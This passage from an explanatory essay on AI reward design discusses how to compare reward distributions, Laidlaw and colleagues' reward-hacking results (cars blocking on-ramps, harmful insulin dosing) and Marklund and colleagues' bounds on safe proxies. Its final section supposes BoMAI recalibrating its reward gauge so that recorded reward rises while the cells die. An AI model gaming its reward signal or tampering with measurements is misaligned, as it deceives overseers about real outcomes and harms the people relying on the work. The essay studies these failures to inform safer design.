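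Peters and Gell-Mann regard the idea of a truly one-off gamble as ill-conceived, because every gamble affects what we can do next. They concede that their methods give little insight into such gambles, so their theory is little help with the tissue sample. Their warning about the stock of cells is sound, but the head of the laboratory can act on it without giving up expected values. She could set the reward to 1 in weeks when the stock is at least its original size and to 0 otherwise. In week 100, the technician's expected reward would be 1 and the program's about 0.14.

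### Alternatives to the mean

The head could also compare the two reward distributions in other ways. She could require the program to beat the technician with high probability. She could require stochastic dominance, which means that for every level of reward, the program is at least as likely as the technician to reach that level. Or she could compare tail averages, such as the mean reward on the worst tenth of days.

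Suppose the technician earns 0.70 every day. Each day, Program X has a 90% chance of earning 0.71 and a 10% chance of earning 0, while Program Y has a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of earning 0.69.

| | Program X | Program Y | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.639 | 0.969 | 0.70 |
| Probability of beating the technician | 90% | 90% | – |
| Dominates the technician | No | No | – |
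| Mean of the worst tenth of days | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

X looks as good as Y by probability of winning, although X ruins a tenth of the batches. Y fails both dominance and the tail average because it is 0.01 behind on its bad days. Computing the tail average over a longer period solves this problem. If the days are independent, Y averages about 0.96 even in the worst tenth of years.

Comparisons based on the probability of winning can also be intransitive. Suppose one program scores 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, a second scores 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, and a third scores 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. All three have a mean score of 0.5. If their results are independent, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

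Everyone who prefers more reward to less will accept a ranking based on dominance, whatever their attitude to risk. But dominance can hide a loss in one environment when it is applied to an average over several. Suppose two environments are equally likely. The technician earns 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while the program earns 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The program's overall distribution dominates the technician's, even though the program earns 0.5 less in the second environment.

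### When the reward is a poor measure

Changing how we summarize the reward doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, distinguish the true reward, which represents what the designer wants, from a proxy, which the agent maximizes. They define reward hacking as what happens when the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, but a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is the technician's, reward hacking is the same as falling short of the human reference.

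In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates human driving, under which higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. A program trained on average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

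Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The last column shows results for programs trained with a penalty for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
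| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

These results are for the best penalty strength, which a designer would find harder to choose without access to the true reward. For the language model, a larger learned reward model stood in for the true reward.

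The penalty comes from a theorem. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among state-action pairs. It is infinite if the new policy does something that the base policy never does.

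Suppose an optical gauge supplies the reward, and its readings have a correlation of 0.8 with the usable share of a batch when the technician is working. Two programs each raise the reading by half a standard deviation. The first spends 7 per cent of its time in conditions where the technician spends 1 per cent, and otherwise divides its time as she does. Then χ² is about 0.36, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17 standard deviations. The second spends 20 per cent of its time in those conditions, which raises χ² to about 3.6. The lower limit on its true gain is about −0.8 standard deviations, so it could be much worse than the technician.

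Small differences from the technician's actions can accumulate, so staying close to those actions in each state is not enough. In the insulin simulation, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in the states a policy reaches as well as in its actions.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe for an agent that knows its environment completely. The agent maximizes a reward that depends only on outcomes. They compare the agent's expected true reward with two reference values. The first is what a policy can achieve without information about the environment or the designer's wishes, which they interpret as the designer's position before deploying any AI.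 The second is what the capable agent achieves when it maximizes a reward function unrelated to those wishes. They assume the second value is much lower than the first, and set a safety threshold V† between the two.

Their first theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

(1/p) × D(V†, q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The number q is the value for the unrelated reward function plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability q.

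The factor 1/p arises because a safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be unattainable, and the designer then has to describe another. If one outcome in a billion is attainable, the designer has to list about a billion safe outcomes before the agent can expect to find one it can bring about.

For V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is manageable. It becomes prohibitive only if p or q is far smaller, which Marklund and colleagues consider realistic. They suggest that one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

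The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups with equal rewards, and p is the probability of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this probability may be just as small, assuming that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. If attainability were independent instead, a group of 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 0.001, would contain at least one attainable outcome 63 per cent of the time, and the extra factor would almost disappear. The theorem therefore shows how a capable agent could cause a disaster by pursuing a slightly wrong objective, but not that real objectives meet its conditions.

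A third theorem concerns agents that don't optimize as hard. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some limit on optimization will let the agent do better than the designer's starting position, but the theorem doesn't identify either one. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, the limit keeps the agent close to policies that are already safe.

### How a guarantee about reward can leave people worse off

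Suppose BoMAI runs the laboratory and receives its reward from the optical gauge. If it recalibrates the gauge, every batch scores 1 and the cells die. The technician would never do this. Her recorded reward is 0.7 a day, and 0.7 of each batch is usable.

| | Recorded reward per day | Usable share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| BoMAI after recalibrating the gauge | 1 | 0 |

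All the assumptions of BoMAI's theorem can hold here, including prior support, because one of BoMAI's world-models may correctly predict what the gauge will show after any action. The theorem's guarantee then holds for the recorded reward. Better predictions only strengthen BoMAI's prediction that recalibrating the gauge will raise the recorded reward, and a trial comparing recorded rewards would show BoMAI ahead of the human.

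A reward that accurately counts usable cells still leaves out the technician's income, which she may lose if the program takes over her job. A theorem that compares the program's performance with hers therefore doesn't show that she is better off.

Guarantees that don't rely on observed rewards hold up better. Plaut and colleagues' agent never sees a payoff, so its guarantee also covers the usable share, provided the mentor's answers apply to similar situations. If L is large enough, the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs also implies that the agent's own policy won't recalibrate the gauge before a mentor does. But gauges need occasional recalibration, and after the technician has done it for good reasons, the agent may eventually do it when it shouldn't.
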